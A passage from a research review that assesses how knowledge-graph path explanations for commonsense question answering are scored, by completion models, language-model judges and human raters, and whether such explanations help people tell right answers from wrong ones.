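The true triples in the test were also too easy. Jastrzębski and colleagues compared them with the training data and found that about 87% were minor rewordings of training triples, some with a different relation. They then split the test triples into thirds by distance from the training data. A neural network that Li and colleagues had built alongside Bilinear AVG had an F1 of 0.950 on the closest third and 0.720 on the farthest. Wang and colleagues use Bilinear AVG on triples that ConceptNet lacks, where the 92.5% is least likely to hold.

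Liang and McGuinness tested Bilinear AVG itself on their dictionary triples. For each of 12 relations, they judged 50 triples that it had scored at 0.9 or higher. The share of valid triples was 50% for UsedFor, 44% for AtLocation and only 6% for CreatedBy. This is a harsh test, because when most candidates are invalid, even a good scorer scores many invalid ones highly. A pretrained generator probably supplies better candidates. But Liang and McGuinness also ran two other scoring models on the same triples, and the three rankings were almost uncorrelated (absolute correlations below 0.01).

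So the completion scores of 59.31 and 53.27 are weak evidence that the pretrained generator writes truer triples. It probably does, since human raters also preferred its paths, by a much wider margin. The 0.5 cut-off adds little evidence, because Li and colleagues tuned their own cut-off on separate data, and even the scratch generator's averages are above 0.5.

### When one hop is broken

Averaging can also hide a weak triple. A path with two new triples that score 0.99 and 0.16 averages 0.58 and passes, even though one false step is enough to make a chain of reasoning fail. *KagNet*, the early fused model that multiplies its estimates along the path, would give this path 0.16. *CREATE* (2026), a test of how well language models find connections between entities, requires the triples to be true and rates the path by its least specific one. Either rule suits an explanation better than an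 average does.

Wang and colleagues also exclude from the average any triple that ConceptNet already contains. This is reasonable if the graph is reliable, but ConceptNet contains errors, such as the entry that lists bats as a place to find a cave. The average does not penalize a path for including such a triple.

Bilinear AVG gives an odd result for a later generator, *CoSe-Co* (Bansal, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022). This generator is a language model trained on about 290,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences and ConceptNet paths. It takes the whole question as input, whereas Wang and colleagues' generator takes only two entities. Its new triples scored 0.414 on average, slightly lower than the triple stating that a gift is a birthday party.

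This does not mean that the paths were worse. Bansal and colleagues averaged over triples with at least one new *entity*, where Bilinear AVG is likely to be least reliable, whereas most of the new triples from Wang and colleagues' generator link entities that ConceptNet already has. Other evidence favours CoSe-Co. With the same answering module, its paths led to 72.87% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, against 71.19% for Wang and colleagues' paths. Evaluators found its paths more relevant to the question in 62 of 150 cases and less relevant in 38.

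Bansal and colleagues also define novelty differently, as the share of entities in a path that appear in no training path. Their figure of 23.28% therefore cannot be compared with Wang and colleagues' 75.82%. If "harmony", "committing perjury" and "make peace" all appear in the training paths, the perjury path has a novelty of zero by Bansal and colleagues' definition, although it counts as fully novel by Wang and colleagues' definition.

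They add a measure of *diversity*. For each sentence they generate five paths, and for each pair of paths they compute

diversity = 1 − (entities in both paths / entities in either path)

The one-hop paths from "fungus" to "cave" and from "fungus" to "basement" share one entity out of three, so their diversity is 0.67. CoSe-Co's paths averaged 0.43. Diversity is useful in a system meant to approach a question from several angles, but it doesn't measure quality. When Bansal and colleagues let the generator choose words more freely, the paths became more diverse but less relevant.

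### Learning what people find natural

All the completion scores above rate triples one at a time, so they can miss faults in how the triples fit together. Zhou, Schockaert and Shah (2019), in *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness*, trained a model to score whole paths. They showed crowd workers two ConceptNet paths at a time and asked which was more natural, deliberately without defining the word. This gave them about 90,000 judgements. Their model reads a path step by step and gives it a score m, and the predicted probability that a person prefers path 1 to path 2 is

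e^(m_1) / (e^(m_1) + e^(m_2))

If one path scores one point higher than another, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer it. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The scores therefore have no threshold above which a path is acceptable, and the more natural of two paths may still be nonsense.

People often disagreed about naturalness. Zhou and colleagues had 16 people judge each of 59 pairs, and calculated that always predicting the majority choice would match an individual's choice only 70.1% of the time. Their model reached 68.2% on paths among words related to science and 67.9% on paths among common English words. Simple rules, such as preferring the shorter path, scored between 47% and 58%. Of these early scorers, Zhou and colleagues' model has the best evidence of agreement with people.

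But the crowd workers saw no question, so naturalness cannot include relevance to one. A natural path can also be an unsound argument. One of the model's highest-ranked paths between "health" and "computer" goes through "disease" and "virus", but the virus that causes disease is not the kind found in a computer. Each triple is true for some meaning of its words, so a scorer that checks each triple separately would probably accept the path too.

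### Language models as judges

More recent projects tend to use a large language model to judge the path. The model can use the question to detect that "virus" has changed its meaning, and it can apply whatever standard the prompt describes, though these standards differ a good deal. *GraphWalker* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10 on which full marks require a path to be complete, correct and the most efficient route to the answer, so a sound path with a detour loses points. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026) describes a yes-or-no check of *sufficiency*, meaning whether the retrieved triples are enough to logically entail the correct answer. It uses this check to compare ways of building a graph.

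How far such judges agree with people is less clear. *GRID* (2026), which extracts graphs from security texts, compared a language model's verdicts on single triples with those of three human reviewers. The model and the reviewers agreed on 325 of 378 items, or 86.0%. Agreement was 80.6% on whether an extracted triple was correct, which is the closest match to validity. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the reviewers saw the model's verdict and recorded whether they agreed with it, instead of judging independently. Judging a whole path against a question is also harder than judging a single triple.

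In *MultiHal*, Lavrinovics, Hose and colleagues (2025) collected 140,000 Wikidata paths for questions from existing datasets and had GPT-4o mini rate each whole path for relevance from 1 to 5. They kept only paths rated 4 or 5, which left 25,900. To check the ratings, they gave questions and paths to another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and measured how close its answers came to the correct ones. The correlation between rating and closeness was 0.485, and 0.430 when Gemini 2.0 Flash also supplied the ratings.

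This check is useful for building a dataset, but it doesn't measure agreement with people or reliance on the path. The judge is given the correct answer and told to give a 5 to a path that states it explicitly, and giving a model such a path improves its answer. Easy questions may also have clearer paths and better answers, which would produce a correlation even if the paths had no effect on Gemini's answers.

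Some scorers use no judge. Choi, Jeong and Park (2026), in *KARMA*, rank the paths between two entities by how often their intermediate entities recur among all the paths found. They warn that the top path may not be correct. A well-connected entity will recur whether or not it matters. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) measures relevance by information content and finds that its system's paths score higher than those of two other systems. But training rewarded the system for relevance measured in this way, so a high score was to be expected.

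Better language models will presumably be better at judging whether a path is true, relevant and sufficient. But these, like connection, novelty, diversity and naturalness, are properties of the path and the question, so anyone could compute the scores without running the model that answers. In Wang and colleagues' linear model, setting the weights on the path vector to zero would stop the paths from affecting any answer, but it would not change any number in their table of path scores.

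## How people rate the paths

Two 2020 papers, both co-written by Peifeng Wang and Xiang Ren, reported nearly opposite results when people rated knowledge paths for CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA questions. Wang and colleagues reported scores between 85% and 89% for the validity and relevance of their generated paths. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues collected ratings of the paths that received the most attention in MHGRN, the fused model that passes messages along paths. On a scale from 0 to 1, these ratings averaged about 0.36 for whether a path made sense and about 0.1 for relevance.

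Both studies measured plausibility, not faithfulness. Citing only one of the two results gives a misleading picture of how plausible people find the paths.

### Generated paths on a five-point scale

Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 50 paths per dataset from each of their two generators, one that started from GPT-2 and one trained from scratch. Three annotators saw each path with its question and answer options. They rated how valid the path was and how relevant it was to the question, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very"). Each figure in the results is based on 150 scores.

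The paper does not explain how these scores became percentages, but the arithmetic suggests that Wang and colleagues divided the average by 5. The 150 scores can add up to at most 750, and a total of 669 gives exactly 89.20%. If a rating of 1 had counted as 0%, no total would give that figure. Seven of the eight published figures fit division by 5. (The exception is 87.53, which may be a typing error.)

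On this scale, a path that all three annotators rated "not at all" valid still gets 20%. The table shows the published scores and, in brackets, what they become if the lowest rating counts as 0%.

| Dataset and generator | Validity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, pretrained | 89.20 (86.5) | 87.53 (84.4) |
| CommonsenseQA, from scratch | 60.13 (50.2) | 70.53 (63.2) |
| OpenBookQA, pretrained | 84.93 (81.2) | 88.13 (85.2) |
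| OpenBookQA, from scratch | 53.73 (42.2) | 74.00 (67.5) |

The pretrained generator still does well after the correction, and its lead in validity grows from about 30 points to between 36 and 39. That lead is the study's most convincing result, because a gap this large is unlikely to arise by chance in a sample of 50 paths. However, Wang and colleagues do not report how much the annotators agreed, or whether they knew which generator had written each path.

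The relevance scores are harder to interpret. On both datasets, the annotators rated the scratch generator's paths higher for relevance than for validity. This makes sense if they took "relevant" to mean roughly "on the right topic", because even a false path like the one about perjury mentions the right things.

The scores also don't separate paths to right answers from paths to wrong ones. Since one CommonsenseQA path in five leads to the right answer, a random sample of 50 should include about 40 that lead to wrong options. Even if all three annotators gave the other ten paths a 5 for relevance, those 40 would need to average 4.2 to reach the published average of about 4.4. So the annotators evidently found paths to wrong answers highly relevant too. This is reasonable, since "fungus, found at, toenails" is relevant to a question about where fungus grows. A high relevance score therefore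 doesn't show that a path supports the right answer over the others.

Wang and colleagues also call their paths "typically interpretable", but nobody rated interpretability. Their evidence is a discussion of selected examples, and the 13 questions they print all come with paths to the correct answer. Even among these, the quality of the paths varies. For a question about what is likely to satisfy someone's curiosity, the pretrained generator's path runs from "curiosity" through "find information" and "read" to "hear news", and its last triple means that hearing news requires reading. The scratch generator's shorter path, "curiosity, causes desire, hear news", is arguably the better explanation.

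### The paths with the most attention

Raman and colleagues sampled 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. For each answer option, including the wrong ones, they took the path with the most attention. Three people rated each path's *readability* (whether it makes sense) and *usability* (whether it is relevant to the question and that option), and a majority vote decided the final rating. Raman and colleagues did the same with a corrupted version of ConceptNet, in which a program had replaced the relations with implausible ones.

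| Source of the paths | CommonsenseQA readability | CommonsenseQA usability | OpenBookQA readability | OpenBookQA usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Corrupted ConceptNet | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

The second row serves as a control. On OpenBookQA, the corruption made the paths clearly less readable. On CommonsenseQA, it made almost no difference to readability, and the corrupted paths scored slightly higher for usability. Raman and colleagues suggest that this is because CommonsenseQA was built from ConceptNet, so the entities in a path tend to fit the question whatever the relation between them. This explanation is plausible, but the study was small and the raters often disagreed.

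The measure of agreement here is *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose raters call 30% of paths readable. Two raters who answered at random at that rate would both say yes 9% of the time and both say no 49% of the time, so they would agree on 58% of paths. If the real raters agree on 66%, kappa is (0.66 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.19.

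Raman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.19, which by convention counts as "slight" agreement. But kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree, if nearly all the answers are the same. For example, if raters called only 8% of paths usable, they would agree on 85% of paths by chance, and a kappa of 0.19 would mean that they agreed on 88%. Raman and colleagues give a single kappa for the whole study, so it is unclear how often their raters disagreed.

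Both scales are supposed to stop at 1, but one printed example has a usability of 2.0. The example is about a man who chose not to print his cards because he wanted them to be more personal, and its path, "print, antonym, handwritten", has a readability of 1.0. The 2.0 could be a misprint, or the raters may have used a longer scale that the team later converted. If the figures in the table are unconverted, usability was even lower relative to its maximum than it looks.

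Raman and colleagues conclude that people struggle to read or use paths that MHGRN "successfully utilizes". The ratings support the claim that people struggle with the paths, but MHGRN's correct answers do not show that it used them, because its text encoder might have produced those answers without any path.

### Why the two results differ

The studies differ in at least six ways.

| | Wang and colleagues | Raman and colleagues |
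|---|---|---|
| Paths | Generated | Retrieved from ConceptNet |
| Relations | No RelatedTo, Synonym or Antonym | Antonym, at least, is included |
| Selection | Random | Most attention, on questions answered correctly |
| Meaning of relevance | To the question | To the question and the option |
| Scale | 1 to 5, as a percentage of 5 | 0 to 1 |
| Combining ratings | Average | Majority vote |

No study has varied these factors one at a time with the same raters, so nobody knows how much each contributes. But rough calculations and two other rating studies help narrow it down.

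Majority voting pushes low scores lower. If three raters voted yes or no independently, and each found 17.5% of paths usable, a majority would find only about 8% usable. So averaging the votes might have doubled the usability score on CommonsenseQA, but the score would still be far below 84%.

How raters interpreted relevance could matter more. A rater who judges a path against both the question and the option "toenails" may reject "fungus, found at, toenails" because toenails are not a geological feature. If raters rejected every path to a wrong option, usability could not exceed 0.20 on CommonsenseQA, where one option in five is right, or 0.25 on OpenBookQA, where one in four is. The actual scores of 8% and 11% would then mean that raters accepted about 40% of the paths to right answers on CommonsenseQA and 44% on OpenBookQA, which is still poor but much less extreme. This would not explain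 the gap between validity and readability, though, because a path to a wrong option can still make sense.

The source of the paths probably explains some of that gap. In *CO-NNECT*, Becker, Korfhage and colleagues (2021) had the same people rate generated and retrieved paths. These paths linked two sentences of an argument instead of a question and an answer. For example, "waste" leads through "recycle" to "environmental protection". They compared a classifier that picks a single relation to link two concepts, a generator that can add concepts in between, and a program that retrieves paths from ConceptNet.

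Two annotators with a background in linguistics looked at 100 sentence pairs from each of two datasets. They rated each path on five levels, from "very relevant" to "misleading". On the first dataset, they rated 89% of the classifier's paths relevant or very relevant, compared with 77% of the generator's and 58% of the retrieved ones. The figures for the second dataset were almost identical.

The retrieved paths had some disadvantages that have little to do with retrieval itself. More than 70% of their relations were the uninformative RelatedTo. When Becker and colleagues replaced as many of the vague relations as they could with more specific ones, the share of relevant paths rose from 58% to 64% on the first dataset and to 66% on the second. The classifier and the generator could also leave a pair without a path, and did so more often than the retrieval program on the first dataset, which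 may have avoided some bad paths. Wang and colleagues' generator also avoids RelatedTo, but it cannot skip a difficult pair.

Generated paths may well look better than retrieved ones, probably in part because of the choice of relations. But 58% is far from the scores Raman and colleagues found, so the source of the paths probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Do people prefer the paths that influenced the model?

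The gap may also exist because Wang and colleagues chose paths at random, while Raman and colleagues chose the ones with the most attention. If fused models tend to put weight on paths that make little sense to people, choosing by attention would lower the ratings.

In *SALKG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested something close to this, using *saliency* instead of attention. A path's saliency estimates how far the path pushed the model towards the correct answer. One way to calculate it is to delete the path and measure the change in that answer's probability. Saliency reflects what the model relied on more closely than an attention weight does.

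They used a version of Wang and colleagues' answering model, and took 25 CommonsenseQA training questions it had answered correctly and 25 it had answered incorrectly. For each question, they selected the paths with the highest, median and lowest saliency from the paths for the model's answer. Ten annotators, who were also shown the correct answer, rated how useful each path was for predicting the model's answer, from 0 ("definitely not useful") to 2 ("definitely useful").

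| Saliency of the path | All questions | Answered correctly | Answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1.091 | 1.298 | 0.884 |
| Median | 1.222 | 1.320 | 1.124 |
| Lowest | 1.060 | 1.182 | 0.938 |

The differences between the rows are small compared with the ratings' standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.8. Chan and colleagues conclude that saliency does not align strongly with human judgement.

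That conclusion is reasonable, but the column for all questions is misleading. Chan and colleagues define a path as highly salient if it pushes the model towards the *correct* answer. When the model answers wrongly, the most salient path is therefore the one that pushed hardest *against* its answer. The annotators, however, rated how well each path supported the model's answer. If Chan and colleagues selected the paths by this score, and the score closely matched human judgement, high-saliency paths would get high ratings in the half of the sample that the model answered correctly and low ratings in the other half. Averaging the two halves would hide this match.

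The ratings in the separate columns do differ slightly in those directions. The highest-saliency paths were rated 0.12 higher than the lowest on correctly answered questions and 0.05 lower on the others. But the median paths got the best ratings in both columns, which would not happen if the relationship were strong. Any link between influence and usefulness is probably weak.

The form of the paths may also have made the ratings less clear. In the examples that Chan and colleagues print, the middle entity of every two-hop path is "x", as in "teakettle, is a kind of, x; x, is used for, water". If the annotators saw paths like this, that could help explain why they found them hard to judge.

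In a second study, Chan and colleagues compared whole graphs instead of single paths. The annotators rated three random paths from each of 23 graphs that had helped the model and 23 that had not. The average ratings were 0.929 for the graphs that had helped and 0.935 for the others. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that three paths are a small sample of a graph that can contain hundreds, so this comparison adds little.

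People can also find facts helpful when those facts did not help the model. *MMCOMET* (2026) introduces a knowledge graph that combines everyday facts with images. It reports that annotators generally found the retrieved facts helpful for the task, even for examples where the facts had not improved the model's score over the baseline.

### Shorter paths

People seem to prefer short paths, but the evidence is limited. In each of the two datasets, Becker and colleagues found ten sentence pairs for which the classifier gave a one-hop path and the generator a longer one. Annotators preferred the shorter path for nine of the ten pairs in each dataset. With only ten pairs, a result of 90% is compatible with a true preference rate from about 60% to 98%.

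The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of length from that of method, because all the short paths came from the classifier. When both methods produced a one-hop path for the same concepts, the annotators preferred the classifier's in 64% of cases and the generator's in 7%, and found the two equally good in the rest. They may therefore have preferred shorter paths partly because they preferred the classifier's choice of relation.

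The annotators' comments on the longer paths suggest that length did matter, though. In the first dataset, all ten longer paths contained an irrelevant or uninformative entity, and half contained a misleading one. But three of the ten also contained an entity that was important for the explanation and missing from the short path, as did two in the second dataset. So always showing the shortest path would sometimes leave out an important part of the explanation.

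### Why some raters agree and others do not

*Ranking and Selecting Multi-Hop Knowledge Paths to Better Predict Human Needs* (Paul and Frank, 2019) reports much better agreement than Raman and colleagues got. Paul and Frank's model takes a short story and predicts which need, such as rest or status, explains a character's feelings. A program selects ConceptNet paths that link words in the story to the need. In one example, a man drives home after an exhausting day, and the path runs from "exhausting" through "fatigue" to "rest".

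Three experts rated the paths for 50 story sentences on four levels:

- +2 if the path gives exactly the missing link between the sentence and the need
- +1 if only part of the path does
- 0 if the path is irrelevant but its two ends are related in a relevant way
- −1 if the path is completely irrelevant

By majority vote, raters judged 34% of the selected paths relevant and another 24% partly relevant, for a total of 58%. Agreement between the raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.76. The retrieval program that Becker and colleagues tested was based on this one and also totaled 58%. The exact match must be partly luck, because the tasks and scales were different.

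These scores are for favourable cases, since all the paths led to the correct need. They don't show how many paths to incorrect needs the experts would have accepted.

Agreement among raters varies widely across the studies. *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017) had crowd workers judge whether a fact followed from a chain of documents, and their agreement was low.

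| Study | Raters per item | Levels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | 5 | Not reported |
| Raman and colleagues | 3 | Unclear | 0.19 |
| Chan and colleagues, single paths | 10 | 3 | 0.13 |
| *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Paul and Frank | 3 | 4 | 0.76 |
| Becker and colleagues | 2 | 5 | 0.81 |

Chan and colleagues say their low kappa suggests that agreement with human judgement may be the wrong way to measure an explanation's quality, because people "can hardly agree" on what is useful. They prefer to judge explanations by whether training on them improves the model. But the last two rows show that people can agree about knowledge paths under some conditions. Paul and Frank defined what each level meant for a path, and Becker and colleagues wrote an annotation manual, whereas "possibly useful" leaves much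 more to each rater's judgement.

Clear instructions may not be the only reason for the two high figures. Both come from people with relevant training, who may share habits of judgement that ordinary users lack. Developers can't assume that the public and experts with a manual will find the same paths convincing. Kappas are also only roughly comparable between studies with different scales and proportions of good paths.

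### What a rating study should include

A useful study would have people rate the paths for every answer option without telling them which is correct, then report the scores for right and wrong options separately. Raman and colleagues collected ratings for every option but published only a single average. Separate scores matter because a good argument can make a wrong answer look better. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reasons written by language models affect how plausible people find an answer, in tests that included both correct and incorrect CommonsenseQA options. If paths to wrong options score as well as paths to right ones, the ratings show that the system can write a convincing path to an answer whether or not it is correct.

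The study also needs random paths as a control, preferably with the same end points and number of hops as the system's paths. Without them, it is hard to tell whether 0.36 is a low readability score or about what any ConceptNet path would get. Raman and colleagues' corrupted graph is a partial control, and it suggests that on CommonsenseQA the relations contributed little to how readable people found a path.

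Validity and relevance need separate questions, because a path can be true but irrelevant. *AdaPath* (2026) does this well in its test of biomedical question answering. Nine experts, each with more than seven years of experience, saw the outputs of three systems in random order and rated their reasoning without knowing which system had produced it. However, the test covered only 10 questions. For multiple-choice questions, it would help to also ask whether the path favours the given option over the others. Only this question would distinguish "fungus, found at, cave" from "cave, is a, geological feature".

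Raters should also say whether they already knew the answer, because a rater who knows it may fill in a gap in the path without noticing. In the study of document chains, raters knew the fact only 4.6% of the time, so prior knowledge could hardly have affected their judgements. It is a bigger concern with everyday questions, since almost everyone knows that you can find magazines in a bookstore.

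Raters become more consistent with practice. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021) collected 236,000 expert ratings of how relevant facts were to science questions. Three annotators first rated the facts for 120 questions and discussed their disagreements. The researchers also left out about 1,200 facts that only state synonyms, such as "cooler means colder", because models tended to rate these highly although they explain very little. Path studies could also leave out the RelatedTo relation, or at least report its share.

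Finally, the published results should include the original scale, the raw percentage of agreement alongside kappa, and the individual ratings. With the individual ratings, anyone could recalculate Wang and colleagues' scores by majority vote or Raman and colleagues' by average, and so settle at least the part of the disagreement that comes from how ratings are combined. Settling the rest would take a fairly cheap experiment in which the same people use a single scale to rate generated and retrieved paths, half of them chosen at random and half by attention.

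## Whether path explanations help people judge an answer

Suppose a system answers the fungus question with "basement" and displays the path "fungus, found at, basement". A rater could fairly call this path true and relevant. But someone judging the answer should reject "basement", because the question asks for a geological feature and a basement is not one. Researchers can check that judgment against the correct answer, but they have no correct rating against which to check a rating of the path.

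A proper score needs to include both how often people accept the system's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. If an explanation raises both rates by the same amount, it has made people more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

### Judging answers from EXPLAIGNN

Christmann, Saha Roy and Weikum (2023), in *Explainable Conversational Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources via Iterative Graph Neural Networks*, ran a test of this kind on EXPLAIGNN, their system for answering questions in a conversation. After some questions about the novel *Angels and Demons*, a user might ask "who played him in the films?" The system infers that "him" means the character Robert Langdon and that the answer should be a person. It then collects up to 500 snippets of evidence, and a graph neural network discards most of them in stages and chooses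 an answer from the rest. The snippets need not form a path, and they come from Wikipedia's text, tables and infoboxes as well as Wikidata, so this is not purely a test of graph facts.

Christmann and colleagues sampled 600 right answers and 600 wrong ones, and asked crowd workers with good records on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge them. For each answer, the workers saw the conversation, the system's answer, its interpretation of the question and five snippets, but they could not search the web. They said whether they thought the answer was correct, whether they were certain, and why.

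They then removed judgements that seemed to have little to do with the explanation. In these, the worker was certain because of prior knowledge or common sense, or uncertain because the question was unclear. This left 771 of the 1,200 judgements.

| | Judged the answer correctly | Judged it incorrectly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 63.2% | 16.6% | 79.8% |
| Uncertain | 12.9% | 7.3% | 20.2% |
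| Total | 76.1% | 23.9% | 100% |

Workers were right 79.2% of the time when they felt certain (63.2 / 79.8) and 63.9% when they felt uncertain (12.9 / 20.2). Their confidence was therefore informative, but about one in five of the judgements they felt certain about was wrong.

Some of the examples show how evidence can expose an error. EXPLAIGNN gave a wrong answer to a question about the character Christy Plunkett, but according to two of the snippets, the actress Allison Janney had played a different character, Bonnie Plunkett. The worker correctly rejected the answer. Another question was about the footballer Rivaldo's club in 1999. None of the snippets covered that year, and the worker was sensibly uncertain.

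### Two missing numbers

Christmann and colleagues conclude that their explanations are "indeed useful to end users". The paper doesn't report how many of the 771 answers were right, or how well people would have judged them without the snippets, so we can't tell whether 76.1% shows a benefit.

Half the answers in the original sample were right and half were wrong, but the removal of 429 judgements may have changed this balance. If equal numbers of each were removed, a worker who accepted every answer would have scored 50%. If all 429 involved wrong answers, 600 of the remaining 771 answers would be right, and accepting everything would have scored 77.8%, slightly more than the workers did. That extreme is very unlikely, but a milder imbalance is possible. For example, people may find it easier to spot wrong answers by common sense than to confirm right ones. Christmann and colleagues have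 published the study's results, so it should be possible to work out the true share of right answers.

The study also had no condition without explanations, so we can't tell whether the snippets helped. Workers could have judged some answers correctly without them, for example by checking whether the answer was the right type of thing. If they would have judged 60% of answers correctly that way, the snippets added 16 points, but if they would have judged 80% correctly, the snippets lowered their accuracy.

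Adding such a condition would also mean dropping the filter, because people who saw no explanation could not give it as their reason. A fair comparison would have to use all 1,200 judgements. About 587 of the 771 judgements kept by the filter were correct, so accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 49% (587 / 1,200) to 85% (1,016 / 1,200), depending on how many of the removed judgements were correct.

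Nor does the overall score show how often workers accepted wrong answers. If s is the share of answers that are right,

accuracy = s × (right answers accepted) + (1 − s) × (1 − wrong answers accepted)

When half the answers are right (s = 0.5), people who accept 95% of right answers and 43% of wrong ones have an accuracy of 76%, as do people who accept 76% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones. The second group would be much safer users of a medical system because they accept fewer wrong answers.

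### Acceptance and preference

Other studies of explanations from knowledge graphs did not have people judge the answers. *QA2Explanation* (Shekarpour, Nadgeri and Singh, 2020) explains a system that answers a question by identifying its entities, identifying its relations, and building a database query. The explanations fill in a template for each step. For "Did Tesla win a nobel prize in physics?", one explanation shows which entry in the graph the system took "Tesla" to mean.

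The survey had 80 respondents, recruited through a graduate class, research groups and mailing lists. They first rated ten questions and answers without explanations, then rated the same ten with explanations. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated whether they found the answer justified, felt educated about the process, felt involved, and would accept the system in future. Ratings on all four rose with explanations.

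Because everyone saw the explanations second, some of the rise could come from familiarity or from guessing the survey's purpose. The explanations were also unusually good, because the survey included only questions for which a classifier had correctly predicted whether each step succeeded. These predictions determine which template is used for each step. The classifier's accuracy for the three steps was 64%, 60% and 49%, so if its errors were independent, all three templates would be right for only about 19% of questions.

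A larger problem here is that some of the ten answers were wrong. Greater acceptance of a system is good only if people don't also accept more of its mistakes, and the survey could not detect whether they did.

In *KGExplainer*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) instead asked people which explanation they preferred. Their system explains predictions of missing links in a graph, such as who is whose father, by showing a small connected part of the graph. For each of 20 predicted family links, they showed people four explanations, one from their system and three from other methods. People chose KGExplainer's as the best in 65 of 78 cases (83.3%), where random choice would give 25%.

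This is a clear preference, but the respondents did not have to decide whether the predicted link was true. They could choose the best of four explanations even if the link was false. Their task was to choose the best explanation of why the model made the prediction, but they could judge only which one was most convincing.

### Experiments with a comparison group

Three recent experiments do have a comparison group, but they used explanations in ordinary text from language models, so they provide only indirect evidence about knowledge paths.

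Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, which was wrong half the time. The answers had an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that participants were unlikely to solve themselves. Again, half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each condition had 25 people. One group saw only the answer, another saw an explanation supporting it, and a third saw arguments for and against it.

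In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people check factual claims with an AI system. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, and another saw an explanation of its uncertainty. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

| Study and condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
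|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Kim and colleagues: explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Kim and colleagues: sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Kim and colleagues: explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Palod and colleagues: arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Palod and colleagues: arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
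| Warren and colleagues: no explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Warren and colleagues: explanation of verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Warren and colleagues: explanation of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

In all three experiments, people accepted about four percentage points more wrong answers when they saw an explanation supporting the answer. None of these gaps is convincing on its own. Warren and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations, and in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, four points is only about four judgements. Pooled roughly, the three experiments show a rise of about four points with a margin of error of about five, so the harm is likely but not certain.

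The explanations had a benefit too, since people also accepted more right answers, and in two of the experiments this increase was much larger. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right. If the changes found by Kim and colleagues held for a system that is right 90% of the time, explanations would raise the share of correct judgements by

0.9 × 11.0 − 0.1 × 4.6 = 9.4 points

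The gain would be only 1.6 points for a system that is right 40% of the time, which is about how often EXPLAIGNN is right on its test questions. Even in the first case, people would accept more of the system's mistakes, and those may be the harmful ones.

Kim and colleagues got better results with sources, which raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and people who opened them did better on questions the AI got wrong (37.0% correct, against 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them). But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, where the evidence was one click away on the same screen, people opened it much more often, but those given a written explanation were less likely to open all of it (55% to 57%, against 83% without one). A path could have the same effect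 if users treat it as a substitute for looking up its triples.

Visible mistakes in an explanation also help people reject wrong answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's people, then gave figures that come to about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The false triple "Toenail, is a, geological feature" might make users suspicious in the same way, but a path made of true triples, such as the one to "basement", gives no such warning.

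### Why people can like an explanation that doesn't help them

In the same experiments by Kim and colleagues, people's opinions of an explanation revealed little about how well they judged the answer. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses included an explanation, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised participants' confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.47, while their accuracy fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

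Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided explanations were rated helpful most often, in 83.0% of responses, and the answering model's own reasoning text least often, in 56.5%. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations after the answer was produced, so they could not have been a record of how the answering model reached it.

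Research on citations, which like paths are a visible sign of support, points in a similar direction. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025) found that citations raised people's trust in an answer even when they were random, and that trust was lower when people checked them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports an experiment with a representative US sample in which links raised trust even when they were incorrect or invented. In *Search Arena* (2025), which compared AI search responses, irrelevant citations increased users' preference for a response almost as much as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

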